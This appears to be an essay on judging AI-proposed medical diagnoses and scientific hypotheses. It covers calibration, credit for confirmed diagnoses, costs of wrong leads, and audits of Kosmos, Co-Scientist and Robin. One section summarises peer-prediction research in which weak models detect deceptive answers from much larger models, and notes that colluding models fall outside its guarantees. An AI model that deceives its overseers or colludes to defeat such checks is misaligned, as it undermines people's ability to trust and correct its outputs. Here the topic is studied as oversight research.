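Individual teams may have done much better than this average. The contest did not grade calibration, and many teams probably treated the probability as a ranking score. The cut-off that gave the best F-measure was 0.88 for Invitae's program but 0.16 for enGenome's leading model, so the same probability from two teams could mean very different things.

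Predictions of how strongly a variant affects a protein have a similar weakness. In ten earlier CAGI contests, the selected programs ranked the variants moderately well, but their predicted values were typically further from the actual values than if they had guessed the average result every time. Jain and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best R² from each contest averaged −0.19 across the ten contests.

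### What 85.6 against 42.1 shows

On solved cases, the Boston model's confidence averaged 85.6 for consistently right answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. This is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, because the two averages don't show what share of the proposals scored around 85 were right.

The averages could also exaggerate how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The lower average includes cases in which the model reached no answer, and those would naturally have low scores. Suppose there were 15 failures, eight with no answer and a score of 10 each, and seven with a wrong answer and a score of 79 each. Their average would be 42, but the wrong answers would have scored almost as high as the right ones. A table of every score and its outcome would show whether this happened.

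A score that is well calibrated on solved cases would probably be poorly calibrated on unsolved ones, because the base rate of correct proposals is so different. Suppose the model makes one proposal per case, and 80% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones score above 80 in both kinds of case. The share of proposals scoring above 80 that are right would still depend on the base rate.

| | Right proposals | Wrong proposals | Right and above 80 | Wrong and above 80 | Share right above 80 |
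|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 solved cases | 93 | 15 | 74 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 376 unsolved cases | 18 | 358 | 14 | 36 | 29% |

The model separates correct from incorrect proposals equally well in both rows, but a reviewer who had learned from solved cases to trust scores above 80 would be wrong about seven times in ten on unsolved cases. The scores would still be useful, because checking the 50 proposals that scored above 80 would find 14 of the 18 diagnoses.

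To turn the scores into probabilities, the team would have to record what happened to unsolved proposals at every score level, including the low-scoring ones that reviewers would normally skip. It would need a fair number of these outcomes. If six of ten proposals scored around 85 proved right, the 95% interval for the true share would be 26 to 88%, so a true rate of 85% would still be possible. If 30 of 50 proved right, the interval would be 45 to 74%, and the team could conclude that the scores were too high. OpenAI lists calibrated uncertainty among what future studies will need.

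### Scoring proposals against one another

Economists have developed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. *Peer prediction* scores an answer by how well it helps predict another participant's answer. The idea is that two people who have looked carefully at the same thing will tend to report related observations, while a careless or dishonest report will be little help in predicting what others say.

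Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the method to language models. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's:

source's score = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

Suppose the expert assigns a 10% probability to the target naming *HSPB8*. The source then names *HSPB8*, and the expert raises its estimate to 40%. If the target also names *HSPB8*, the source's score is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. If the target names a different gene, the source's score is about −0.41, because the expert had cut the probability of every other answer by a third. The competing models alternate as source and target, and the expert does not compete. A model's final score is its average as a source. The expert is scored on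 the accuracy of its estimates with a logarithmic rule, which is proper in the same sense as the Brier score.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are then an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. No participant can expect to do better in any other equilibrium. The proof assumes all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption but requires a large and varied pool of participants. Neither proof covers models that collude.

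The method worked well in experiments on 37,079 questions across 85 subjects. Larger models earned higher scores, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters could help distinguish honest from deceptive answers by far larger models. A model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

Peer prediction can reward honest but wrong answers when models share a mistake. If several models have learned from the same mistaken paper, each can honestly name the same wrong gene and earn a high score for predicting the others' answers. A model that rejected the gene because a healthy parent carries the same variant would score worse.

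Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. In one large collection of results, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance, and in another, 97.5% of pairs did. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve. Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. All four models were wrong on six questions.

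Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model finds the right gene in 20 of 100 cases, with both right in ten cases and both wrong in 70. If their errors are spread evenly and independently over ten wrong genes, they will name the same wrong gene in about seven cases, so when they agree they are right 10 times out of 17, or 59%. If shared training makes them choose the same wrong gene in half of the 70 cases, they are right only 10 times out of 45, or 22%, which is hardly better than the 20% for one model alone.

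The unsolved families in the CAGI contest show another problem with rewarding agreement. Three teams proposed the *TCF4* variant, but only one proposed the correct pair of *ASNS* variants, so a score based on agreement would have favoured the variant that was easier to find. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the leading teams' candidates overlapped more in the solved families than in the unsolved ones. Those teams had used quite different methods, whereas models from the same team tended to agree with each other regardless. The eight models that ranked *TCF4* highly are therefore better counted as three proposals, one from each team.

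A team that wants to use agreement between two models could first measure how often they name the same gene for different patients. This rate would reflect their tendency to name well-known genes, and the team could subtract it from the rate at which they agree on the same patient. The team could also check for errors that come from interpreting the same file in the same way by giving the models different evidence about a patient, such as the symptoms to one and the variant table to the other. If both still named the same gene, the match would be more informative, though both could have learned the same false link between that gene and the disease.

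## How much of a confirmed diagnosis to credit to the AI

When a laboratory confirms a diagnosis that a model proposed, people tend to say that the AI solved the case. They may mean that the proposal was right, that it was new, that it changed what happened to the patient, or that the model did the important part of the work. The laboratory test is evidence only for the first claim. Four invented patients show how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

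| Patient | What happened | Right? | New? | Changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Another clinic found the cause years ago, but its letter went to an old address. The model names the same variant, and the family finally hears. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | The model names a variant that nobody had noticed. The hospital's routine search would have flagged it a week later. | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
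| Chloe | The model blames the wrong gene. To check, her doctor orders genome sequencing, which reveals the real cause. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | A geneticist cuts the file down to two variants and asks the model to choose. It picks the right one. | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

An accuracy score would give the model full credit for Ben's case and none for Chloe's, although it helped Chloe far more. But any other reason to order sequencing would have helped Chloe's doctor just as much, so the model's help was lucky and can't be expected to recur. The geneticist contributed most to Dev's diagnosis.

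### Seven diagnoses that someone had already made

A correct proposal is a *rediscovery* if someone had already established the answer without the proposer's team knowing. The Boston study has seven, and OpenAI counts them among the 18 diagnoses. The paper's abstract, reproduced in full below a forum post by Najeeb (2026), *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*, is less clear. It reports "new local diagnoses" in 18 of the 376 cases, but it mentions the seven rediscoveries in a separate sentence and lists rediscoveries as a secondary output, so a reader could easily take them for seven further cases.

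| | Seven are among the 18 | Seven are additional |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that nobody had made before | 11 (2.9%) | 18 (4.8%) |
| All correct diagnoses from the model's leads | 18 (4.8%) | 25 (6.6%) |

OpenAI's version is probably right, because it is explicit, OpenAI staff helped write the paper, and it is the less flattering of the two. The word "local" in the abstract also makes sense if some diagnoses were new only to the Boston team. If so, the yield of diagnoses new to everyone is 2.9% (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 5.2%). The count of 11 is an upper limit, because the team may not have heard of every outside diagnosis.

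The reported yield resolves a similar ambiguity in the European project Solve-RD. Wüstner and colleagues report 441 newly diagnosed families and a "further" 103 whom local experts diagnosed in parallel. The paper gives the overall yield as 11.6%, which is 441 of 3,788 families, so the 441 must already include the 103. Adding the two would give 544 families, or 14.4%. The totals in the Boston study don't resolve the ambiguity there, since the four patient groups add up to 18 on either reading.

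There is a good argument for giving rediscoveries no scientific credit. Someone had already classified the variant and matched it to the patient, but one institution had not told the other. The Boston team might have got the same seven answers by asking the families whether anyone else had tested them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that a hypothesis isn't new merely because the evaluator hasn't seen it before, and recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other source the model could consult before calling an idea novel. For a diagnosis, the search would also need to cover other hospitals' records, which are usually private.

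If an outside laboratory had recorded the diagnosis but nobody had told the family, a rediscovery can matter as much to them as a new discovery, because it ends their search. The Boston result gave nothing new to any family whose outside doctor had already told them the diagnosis, and OpenAI does not say how many of the seven families already knew.

The team could also use rediscoveries to measure how well the model does on cases that had defeated the Boston specialists. To do so, it would need to ask the other families whether they had received a diagnosis elsewhere. If eight of the 376 patients had been diagnosed elsewhere, the model found nearly all of those diagnoses, but if 30 had, it missed most. This would be a hidden-answer test in which nobody in Boston had known the answers, although the model might have had help from public databases to which the outside laboratories had submitted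 their results.

### Credit as time gained

*Counterfactual credit* is the gain over what people would have found anyway by a given date. Once a model's proposal has led to a confirmed diagnosis, its counterfactual credit is:

credit at date *t* = 1 − (probability that someone would have confirmed the diagnosis by *t* without the model)

Suppose a model's proposal leads to a diagnosis in January 2026, and without the model the hospital would have made the same diagnosis when it reread the file in January 2028. A two-year gap is realistic, since the reanalysis studies that Best and colleagues cite had a median interval of about 24 months. The model gets credit for one diagnosis if we count at the end of 2027, but for none if we count at the end of 2028, because the patient would have had the answer by then anyway.

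The patient has still had the answer for two extra years, and nothing that happens later changes that. When an AI system mainly speeds up diagnosis, time gained is therefore a better measure of its contribution than diagnoses gained. If the 2028 review had only a 50% chance of success, the credit would fall to half a diagnosis in January 2028. The expected gain would then be two years plus half the time the patient would have waited after a failed review.

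A diagnosis two years earlier helps some patients more than others. Kyra's muscle disease has no cure, so an earlier answer might not have changed her treatment, though she told ABC News that "it's nice to have a name". Parents deciding whether to have another child may need the answer within months. In OpenAI's public talk about the study, *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Stav Rones, a Manton Center participant who had earlier been misdiagnosed, said that one of the biggest benefits of the correct diagnosis was for family planning. It also allowed him to contact a company developing a drug for his condition.

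It is hard to estimate when someone else would have found the answer. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination* describes 33 new diagnoses from a second look at 553 patients whose data researchers had already analysed in 2020. Eight of them depended on a gene's new entry in the OMIM catalogue. These entries are dated (the one for *GEMIN5* is from 19 May 2021), so a search that relied on OMIM could not have succeeded before then but might have succeeded soon afterwards. In the other 25 cases, the earlier analysis had missed the variant. No later event would have prompted anyone to look for those variants again, and rerunning the same software might not have found them. A new tool may therefore deserve more credit for finding a variant that an earlier analysis missed than for quickly finding one in a newly catalogued gene.

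The credit also depends on what the hospital already does. VCGS's *Automated reanalysis using Talos* announces that this Australian laboratory will run Talos every month on data from all eligible undiagnosed patients since 2019. If the databases Talos uses promptly include a new discovery, the next monthly run can flag the patient's variant, so a language model that named it on the day of publication would speed up the diagnosis by about a month at most. At a hospital that reopens files only when a doctor asks, the same proposal might speed it up by years. As monthly reanalysis spreads, language models will earn less credit for diagnoses that simpler programs can make.

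People often assume that if someone could have found a diagnosis, someone would have. The patient with vitiligo and the *S1PR1* deletion was about the 151st case at a center that has now had some 3,100. The team had examined the file several times without making the connection, although the paper that suggested the gene had been available since about 2000. In the OpenAI talk, Brownstein said that a person with infinite time could have made it. If the proposal proves right, the model will deserve most of the credit for raising it, even though a person could have done every step.

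When several contributors help make a diagnosis, their counterfactual credits may not add up to one. In Solve-RD, the systematic search would also have found most of the local experts' diagnoses that the project could check. Either the experts or the search would have been enough to make those diagnoses, so both get zero credit for them. But if a diagnosis needed an analyst, a model and a laboratory, each gets credit for a whole diagnosis, and the total is three. A hospital can use counterfactual credit to work out what it would lose by dropping one contributor, but not to divide a diagnosis into shares.

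### Who proposed, who selected and who tested

In Boston, the model proposed causes, the reviewers selected the believable ones and a certified laboratory tested them. Before that, people had chosen the cases, coded the symptoms, filtered the variants and corrected the model's recurring mistakes by changing its instructions.

A crude way to compare these contributions is to count how many times each step halved the number of candidates. Getting from 500,000 rows of data to one variant takes about 19 halvings. The analyst's filter left 1,000 to 10,000 rows, which is six to nine halvings. If the model then named four candidates, it did another eight to 11, and the reviewers did the last two. By this measure, the model did roughly half of the narrowing.

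But some halvings are much harder than others. Removing common variants takes little more than a database lookup, while choosing among four plausible genes can take a specialist an afternoon. Counting halvings also leaves out the work on the symptoms and instructions, and it doesn't apply to the 22q11.2 deletion, which the model inferred even though it wasn't listed in the table.

Choosing which hypotheses to pursue can matter as much as generating them. In Solve-RD's early search for known harmful variants, the software returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, or about 6,400 in all. Matalonga and colleagues report that a panel of disease experts reviewed these in bulk before the doctors who had submitted the cases looked at them individually. The 120 cases solved by the time of publication were 2.7% of all cases but 21.2% of those prioritised for follow-up, a rate about eight times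 as high. Someone who saw only the prioritised cases would overestimate the software's precision.

An AI system can also be valuable without proposing any diagnosis. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, scans health records and flags children who may have a rare disease. It does not predict which disease, so specialists and genetic tests have to make the diagnosis. Spichak reports 21 diagnoses so far. The hospital's Ivan Terekhov describes the children it looks for as "lost in the system", and without a flag some might have waited years for a test. ThinkRare may therefore deserve more counterfactual credit per diagnosis than a model that names the exact variant for a patient whose file a specialist was about to reopen. The number of diagnoses credited to it also depends on whether relatives are counted. After one flagged child, Antony, was diagnosed with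 Chung-Jansen syndrome at age ten, tests showed that his mother and brothers had it too.

Some researchers want to calculate shares of credit automatically. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which describes AI agents that generate hypotheses together, reserves a fixed fraction γ of the credit for the agents that coordinated the work. The agents that produced or supported the hypothesis split the rest equally:

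coordinator's share = γ / (number of coordinators)

producer's share = (1 − γ) / (number of producers)

With γ at 0.2, one coordinator and four producers, each agent gets 20% of the credit. An agent that only took part in the same session gets nothing. Anyone can audit the result because it is based on records made when the hypothesis was created. But γ is chosen rather than measured, and the equal split gives the agent that had the idea the same credit as one that supplied a supporting file. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes using such records to pay royalties automatically, so these arbitrary choices would determine how the money is divided.

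A description of who did what is more informative than a percentage. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that papers declare the AI's contributions under standard headings, such as hypothesis suggestion, data analysis or literature review, and name the person responsible for verifying each one. In the Boston study, the model's contributions would be hypothesis suggestion, literature review and perhaps part of the data analysis.

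King sets a higher standard for scientific credit, under which an AI system should have generated the essential hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation of a discovery that probably would not have happened without it. The Boston model generated hypotheses and produced arguments for them, but the deciding tests were mostly routine, and nobody has measured what would have happened without the model. Most geneticists wouldn't meet this standard for most of their diagnoses either. The standard suits claims that a machine made a discovery largely on its own, but it is too strict for everyday clinical work.

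Editorial bodies do not accept AI systems as authors because the systems cannot be held accountable for errors, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) explains. If one of the 18 diagnoses proves wrong, the clinicians will have to answer for it. When people take the blame for a model's failures, the model will look better than it is unless someone counts those failures along with the successes credited to it.

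### Charging for wrong leads

A correct answer is weaker evidence of skill if the system made many guesses. Suppose a patient's table has 1,000 variants and one of them is the cause. A random list of 100 variants would include it 10% of the time, and a single random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. A system that finds the cause in 20% of such cases does so twice as often as chance if it lists 100 candidates, and 200 times as often if it names one.

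Wrong leads also use up time that specialists could have spent on other patients. A hospital can charge for this with a simple rule:

net credit = (diagnoses gained × hours one diagnosis is worth) − hours spent on wrong leads

"Diagnoses gained" are those that nobody would have made by the chosen date without the AI. The hospital decides in advance how many hours of specialist time it would give for one more diagnosis. It also converts the cost of laboratory tests into hours. Suppose it chooses 40 hours per diagnosis and compares two systems on the same 100 cases.

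| | Names one candidate per case | Lists 100 candidates per case |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses gained | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong leads | 95 | 9,992 |
| Net credit at 4.8 minutes per wrong lead | +192 hours | −479 hours |
| Net credit at one hour per wrong lead | +105 hours | −9,672 hours |

The system with the long lists gains three more diagnoses, but it also produces about 3,300 additional wrong leads for each one. Checking them would take 264 hours per extra diagnosis, even at the faster rate, which Solve-RD's experts achieved.

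A lead counts against the AI only if someone checks it. If a list is well ranked, reviewers can stop when they reach the right answer, so the other 90-odd candidates take up no time. In most unsolved cases, though, the right answer isn't on the list, and reviewers will continue to whatever limit they have set. A hospital could reasonably tell them to check the top five and score the system on those alone.

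For Boston, the rule gives only a rough estimate. If the model made 750 to 2,250 proposals and each wrong one took an hour to dismiss, that work took about 67 to 203 hours for each of the 11 new diagnoses. Counting all 18 diagnoses lowers the figure to between 41 and 124 hours, so the estimate again depends on whether rediscoveries count. At 4.8 minutes per proposal, it would be only five to 16 hours per new diagnosis. Most hospitals would probably accept that but might hesitate at 200.

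Some of those proposals have not yet been confirmed or ruled out. The team has already spent the hours on them, so it should count those hours against the AI now and add the diagnosis later if one is confirmed. The rule also leaves out harm to patients, such as an unnecessary biopsy or months of worry about a disease they don't have. A hospital would need to record these harms separately, because no number of specialist hours makes up for them.

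### Credit on the day of the proposal

Giving credit only after confirmation avoids rewarding confident nonsense, but it favours easy proposals. A model that names a variant already listed as pathogenic in ClinVar could be credited within weeks, while confirming a correct proposal about a new disease gene might take years because it requires finding a second patient. Developers rewarded only for quick confirmations would have little reason to build models that make proposals like the one about *S1PR1*.

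Scientists also care about who was first. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that publication in a journal has been the main way to claim priority since the mid-19th century. It quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's description of priority disputes as "frequent, harsh and ugly". Journals normally expect evidence with a claim, but a model can produce thousands of claims before anyone has gathered evidence for them.

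Immediate credit for registering a hypothesis would be easy to abuse. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and there are more than 7,000 rare diseases, which makes at least 140 million possible gene-disease pairs. A short program could register them all in an afternoon. Its owner would then have priority over every later discovery that one of those genes causes one of those diseases, without having told anyone anything useful.

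It is better to record every proposal as soon as it is made and settle the credit later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that nobody can tell afterwards whether an idea came from a person or a machine. People can rewrite a model's output in their own words, and researchers showed that rewording removes hidden watermarks from AI text within months of the first proposals for them. Relying on honesty alone won't solve the problem either, because people have a reason to keep quiet. In 13 experiments cited in the same paper, people lost more trust by admitting they had used AI than by not mentioning it.

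Each entry should include a probability, so that the proposer risks something. One possible rule compares the proposer's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate:

credit = (base rate − outcome)² − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the proposal is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a base rate of 2.5%, a proposal given a 50% probability gains 0.70 if it is right and loses 0.25 if it is wrong. Such proposals raise the total score only if more than about 26% of them are right. Someone who registered all 140 million pairs at 50% would lose heavily, while someone who gave each pair the base rate would score zero. A bold proposal that proved right would gain a lot, however long confirmation took.

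King recommends fixing the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. For a diagnosis, that means saving the patient's packet, the model's version and instructions, the dates of the databases and every candidate, including those the reviewers rejected. Hospitals can't publish patients' files, but they can publish a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that altering the file changes the code. Anyone allowed to see the original could later check that it matches. *DiscoveryRSI* similarly uses hashes to link files to the agents that produced them, and cautions that such links do not show that a hypothesis is correct.

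A dated record also helps to establish what was new. If another group linked *S1PR1* to vitiligo next year, the Boston team could show that its model had already proposed the link. But the paper from about 2000 had recommended considering the gene as a cause, so the general idea did not originate with the model. The model added the narrower claim that this patient's deletion contributes to the vitiligo. A study that confirmed a role for *S1PR1* in vitiligo but found this deletion harmless would support the older paper's suggestion but not the model's claim.

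## AI-proposed hypotheses in other sciences

The vitiligo proposal names a gene, a deletion and a patient, so researchers know which experiments would count for or against it. In other sciences, AI systems often propose vaguer explanations, and they produce them much faster than anyone can test them. Researchers therefore often ask experts or other AI systems to rate the proposals.

### What scientists' ratings measure

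Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected scientists' ratings of AI-proposed hypotheses. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. One language model extracted the puzzle that each paper set out to solve. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and its background, without seeing the authors' own. Each participating author received five of these proposals and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. After discarding careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

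Scientists mostly wanted to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. In the team's statistical model, probability had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

Senior scientists, as measured by citations, rated the proposals no lower than their colleagues did but were less willing to pursue any of them. All the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so some of this reluctance may come from distrust of AI. Senior scientists may also have enough projects already.

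These preferences make sense for someone choosing next year's project, since failed experiments are expensive. They are less helpful for making discoveries. For example, Brownstein would probably have rated the *S1PR1* proposal poorly at first.

Experts' time is scarce, so many developers use a language model to judge hypotheses instead. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and scales as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale. The models placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. The models also favoured AI-written hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average of 6.67 out of nine for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses.

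Training a model on the scientists' preferences helps it predict them. The team trained a fairly small model this way, and in 67% of pairs its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more probable, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, the team found that two reviewers of the same pair of conference submissions preferred the same one 61% of the time, though judging a whole paper is a different task from rating a hypothesis.

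### Why agreeing with experts is different from being right

A future judge that agreed perfectly with the scientists would predict which hypotheses are true exactly as well as the scientists' ratings do. Nobody knows how well that is, because Bao and colleagues did not test the hypotheses.

Let *a* be the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts', and *b* the correlation between the experts' ratings and the truth. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth must then lie within this range:

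*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With perfect agreement, *a* is 1, so the square root is zero and the answer is *b*. If the experts' correlation with the truth were 0.3, a system that agreed with them perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.3.

The formula also limits what we can conclude from poor agreement. With *a* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.3, the range runs from −0.79 to almost 1, so a judge that agrees weakly with experts could in principle be far worse or far better than they are. A judge that rates nearly every hypothesis highly is unlikely to be far better, but only testing the hypotheses could show whether it is.

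The survey could still be used to measure accuracy, because the scientists' answers amount to thousands of dated predictions about which hypotheses are true. If laboratories tested a random sample of a few hundred hypotheses, the team could find out whether the scientists, the language models or the trained judge predicted best.

### An independent audit of Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and writes up its conclusions with little supervision. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audits three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation.

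The first claim was that cells whose DNA-damage genes are more active before irradiation have a stronger response from p53, a protein that helps control what a damaged cell does next. The second was that the activity of two genes, *OGT* and *CDO1*, predicts how strongly radiation turns certain groups of genes down or up in breast cancer cells. The third was that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. For each claim, the auditors calculated how often randomly chosen genes would do at least as well as those Kosmos named.

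| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well | Audit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | refuted |
| *OGT* predicts the genes turned down | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | not supported |
| *CDO1* predicts the genes turned up | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | supported |
| Twelve genes predict relapse | 248 patients | ranks 61.3% of pairs correctly | 1.7% on ranking, 37.4% on size of effect | ambiguous |

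"Refuted" is too strong for the first hypothesis. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, two of which give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in 12 and miss the usual 5% standard. The correlation went in the wrong direction, which counts slightly against the hypothesis, but a larger set of cell lines could still support it.

The verdict on *CDO1* may be too generous because the auditors used the same data as Kosmos, a limitation they acknowledge. About 39 of their 10,000 random genes predicted the response at least as well as *CDO1*, so a system that had searched the whole dataset for strong correlations would have had dozens to choose from and could have written a plausible story about any of them. The audit confirms that the correlation is in the data and that few genes have one as strong. But the data cover only 16 cell lines,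 so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Researchers would have to test other breast cancer cells to learn whether *CDO1* predicts the response in general.

The 12-gene score did better than almost all random gene sets at ranking patients by how soon their cancer returned. But more than a third of the random sets were linked to at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score may mostly reflect how fast the tumour cells are dividing, which many sets of genes would pick up. If so, Kosmos found a real signal that cancer researchers already knew about.

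Three hypotheses are too few to estimate Kosmos's success rate. One success in three is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 1 to 91%, and counting *OGT* and *CDO1* separately would make it one in four. The audit is more useful as an example of how to check such claims, because it needed only public data and modest computing, and it found weaknesses that were not apparent in the fluent write-ups.

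### Co-Scientist's match to an unpublished result

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin have had more laboratory testing. *Nature* published papers on both systems on May 19, 2026.

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. The system uses most of its computing to check hypotheses against papers and databases. These checks can remove ideas that conflict with published facts, but a hypothesis can win every debate and still be false. Bao and colleagues did not study purpose-built systems like this one, so their results for simpler judges may not apply to its tournament.

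Co-Scientist's best-known success was matching a result that researchers had not yet published. Some viruses that infect bacteria spread even though they lack a tail, which such viruses normally use to inject their DNA. A team at Imperial College London had spent years working out that these tailless viruses borrow tails from other viruses. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team held back publication because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist could not have read the answer. The researchers posed the question to the system, and Tiago Dias da Costa called its leading hypothesis "a mirror of the experimental results".

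*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden-answer test with a single question. It presents the test as a way around the wait to validate an AI-generated hypothesis, which can take decades. It's a good idea, and it avoids the main weakness of tests based on published papers. A single match is more impressive if there were many plausible answers and the researchers tried few questions. If an expert could have listed 20 plausible mechanisms, a random guess from that list would be right 5% of the time. If ten teams had each guessed on one such question, the chance of at least one lucky match would be about 40%, and if only the successful teams had reported their results, no one else would know about the misses.

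The match also tested the system's ability to combine published findings. José Penadés, who worked on the virus research, has said that the system put together pieces of the answer that were already in print in different places. The Boston model similarly connected an old paper on *S1PR1* with a patient's deletion. Neither case shows how well a system would do if an essential piece were missing from the literature.

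### New findings in leukaemia, liver disease and blindness

When nobody knows the answer in advance, researchers have to test a hypothesis by experiment. In the *Nature* paper, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to *XScientist* (2026), experts selected five candidates, and three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The result is promising, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the researchers call these experiments an initial validation step, and that expert scientists guided the work.

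*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison between drug targets proposed by an AI, Co-Scientist, and targets chosen by a researcher. Liver fibrosis is the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The team asked Co-Scientist how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to the disease, and it suggested drugs against three targets. They tested these drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. The drug against the third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, had chosen two other targets after reviewing the literature, and drugs against these had no effect.

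This shows that experts' choices can fail too, but it is weak evidence that the AI chose better. If two of the five targets would have worked whoever picked them, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time by chance. Peltz also chose targets other than the AI's, so the best ones may already have been taken. Several of the researchers work for Google, which built the system. The tests used organoids rather than patients, and Guan and colleagues point out that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked good in earlier laboratory models and then failed in clinical trials.

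Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses experimental data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Researchers tested ten drugs it suggested, and Robin's analysis identified one that increased this clearing. Robin then suggested a second set, and the best of these was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

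The team has since confirmed effects in cells taken directly from human eyes, which supports the claim that Robin's drugs change how the cells behave. The claim that ripasudil would help patients also depends on whether clearing more debris slows the disease, which nobody has tested in people. FutureHouse called ripasudil a "novel dAMD treatment" in its first announcement, in May 2025. The abstract of the *Nature* paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), uses the more cautious phrase "promising therapeutic candidates". According to a press summary from Nature Asia, such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

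People also disagreed about how new the idea was. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal to use this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease, while some commenters called it obvious in retrospect. Robin later suggested KL001, an experimental drug that would act through the cells' daily rhythm. This suggestion may be more original, since Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of that mechanism. But nobody has given KL001 to a person, so a trial would be much further off than one of ripasudil.

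### How long confirmation takes in different fields

How soon a proposal can be confirmed depends on what it claims. Robin's prediction about cells took weeks or months to test, since the whole project, from the idea for the system to the submitted paper, lasted two and a half months. Its prediction about patients may take a decade to test. The waits in the table are rough orders of magnitude, counted from when the proposal was written down clearly enough to test.

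| Claim | What settles it | Typical wait | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | a proof-checking program | minutes to hours | whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask |
| A protein binds its target | a binding assay | days to weeks | whether the protein is useful or safe |
| A drug changes cells in a dish | a cell experiment | weeks to months | whether patients benefit |
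| A variant explains an illness | a DNA test and evidence from other patients | weeks to years | whether new evidence will change the classification |
| A new drug helps patients | clinical trials | often ten years or more | rare side effects |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods of checking an AI system's claims by reliability. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement is near the bottom, and a model's own assessment is in the lowest group. The quickest checks are often among the most reliable, which is one reason AI systems have made convincing progress in mathematics. Checking a proof can still take a long time if someone first has to translate an ordinary argument into a form the program can read.

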